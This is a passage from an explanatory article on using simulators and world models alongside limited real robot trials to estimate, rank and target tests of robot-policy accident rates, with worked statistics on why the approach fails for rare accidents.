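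The group tested this with a real arm, about 120 objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and a conventional physics simulator. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, they used 60 paired objects and up to 700 simulated ones. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method saved more than 25% of the hardware trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%.

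The method saved nothing in a third test, where the correlation was −0.05. That test used only the starting positions from which the second policy did best, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The method helps only if the difference $Y_i - S_i$ varies less than the real result $Y_i$.

That condition is very hard to meet when accidents are rare. For a yes/no event, it means roughly that more than half of the simulated accidents must be correct. With Safe-Guard's error rates and a true accident rate of 0.1%, only one in ninety would be correct, and the difference between simulated and real outcomes would have about 75 times the variance of the real outcomes.

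The formula also gives an odd result when the real trials contain no accident: the estimate is about zero, however often the simulator shows accidents. If the real accident rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 94% chance that 60 real trials will contain no accident. If the simulator shows accidents in 5% of scenes, about three of the 60 pairs will then have a simulated accident and no real one, so the correction is −5 points and the estimate is zero. A simulator that shows accidents in 20% of scenes also gives an estimate of about zero.

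*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a variant that lets the tester give simulated results less weight when they are unreliable. This prevents a poor simulator from making the estimate much worse, but weighting cannot add information. With Safe-Guard's error rates, unlimited simulation and the best possible weight, the variant would save about 67% of the real trials if the event happened 30% of the time, 9% if it happened 1% of the time, and 1% if it happened 0.1% of the time. So the approach suits task failure much better than breakage.

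One option is to measure something that varies in every trial. Badithela and colleagues, whose method accepts any score between 0 and 1, gave partial credit, such as 0.25 for a grasp that slipped. A safety tester could score the smallest distance between the gripper and a person's hand, or the speed at which a cup touches the table. This would give an average distance or speed, and the tester would still need other evidence to convert it into an accident rate.

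### Uses that need no accident rate

Developers can find a hazard without knowing how often it occurs. The DeepMind policy that closed a laptop on a pair of scissors needs fixing, however rare such scenes are. False alarms take time to check, but they do not invalidate the hazards that prove real.

Ranking policies is also easier than measuring them. If the detector has the same $r$ and $f$ for policies A and B, the difference between their flagged shares is

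$$q_A - q_B = (r-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

and the false alarm rate that ruined the estimate of a single rate cancels out. This helps to explain how the simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* could rank policies correctly although its success rates were too low. It takes fewer than 200 cases per policy to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one with Safe-Guard's error rates, if the difference should be at least twice its standard error. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes roughly 850,000. The ranking can also be wrong if one policy moves in ways unlike the training data and the world model overrates those movements.

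The best use of these predictions may be to decide what to test on hardware. Suppose a laboratory can run 500 real trials with harmless stand-ins, and 1% of the available scenes are hazardous. If it chose scenes at random, it would find about five hazards. If it chose only flagged scenes, it would find about 52, again assuming Safe-Guard's error rates, even though nine flags in ten are wrong. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, it would probably find one or none at random, and about six among flagged scenes. The DeepMind team also recommends combining large tests in simulation with careful small ones on hardware. Some of the real trials should still go to unflagged scenes, to look for missed hazards. The rule of three applies to these trials too, so 100 without an accident would still be consistent with an accident rate of up to about 3% in such scenes.
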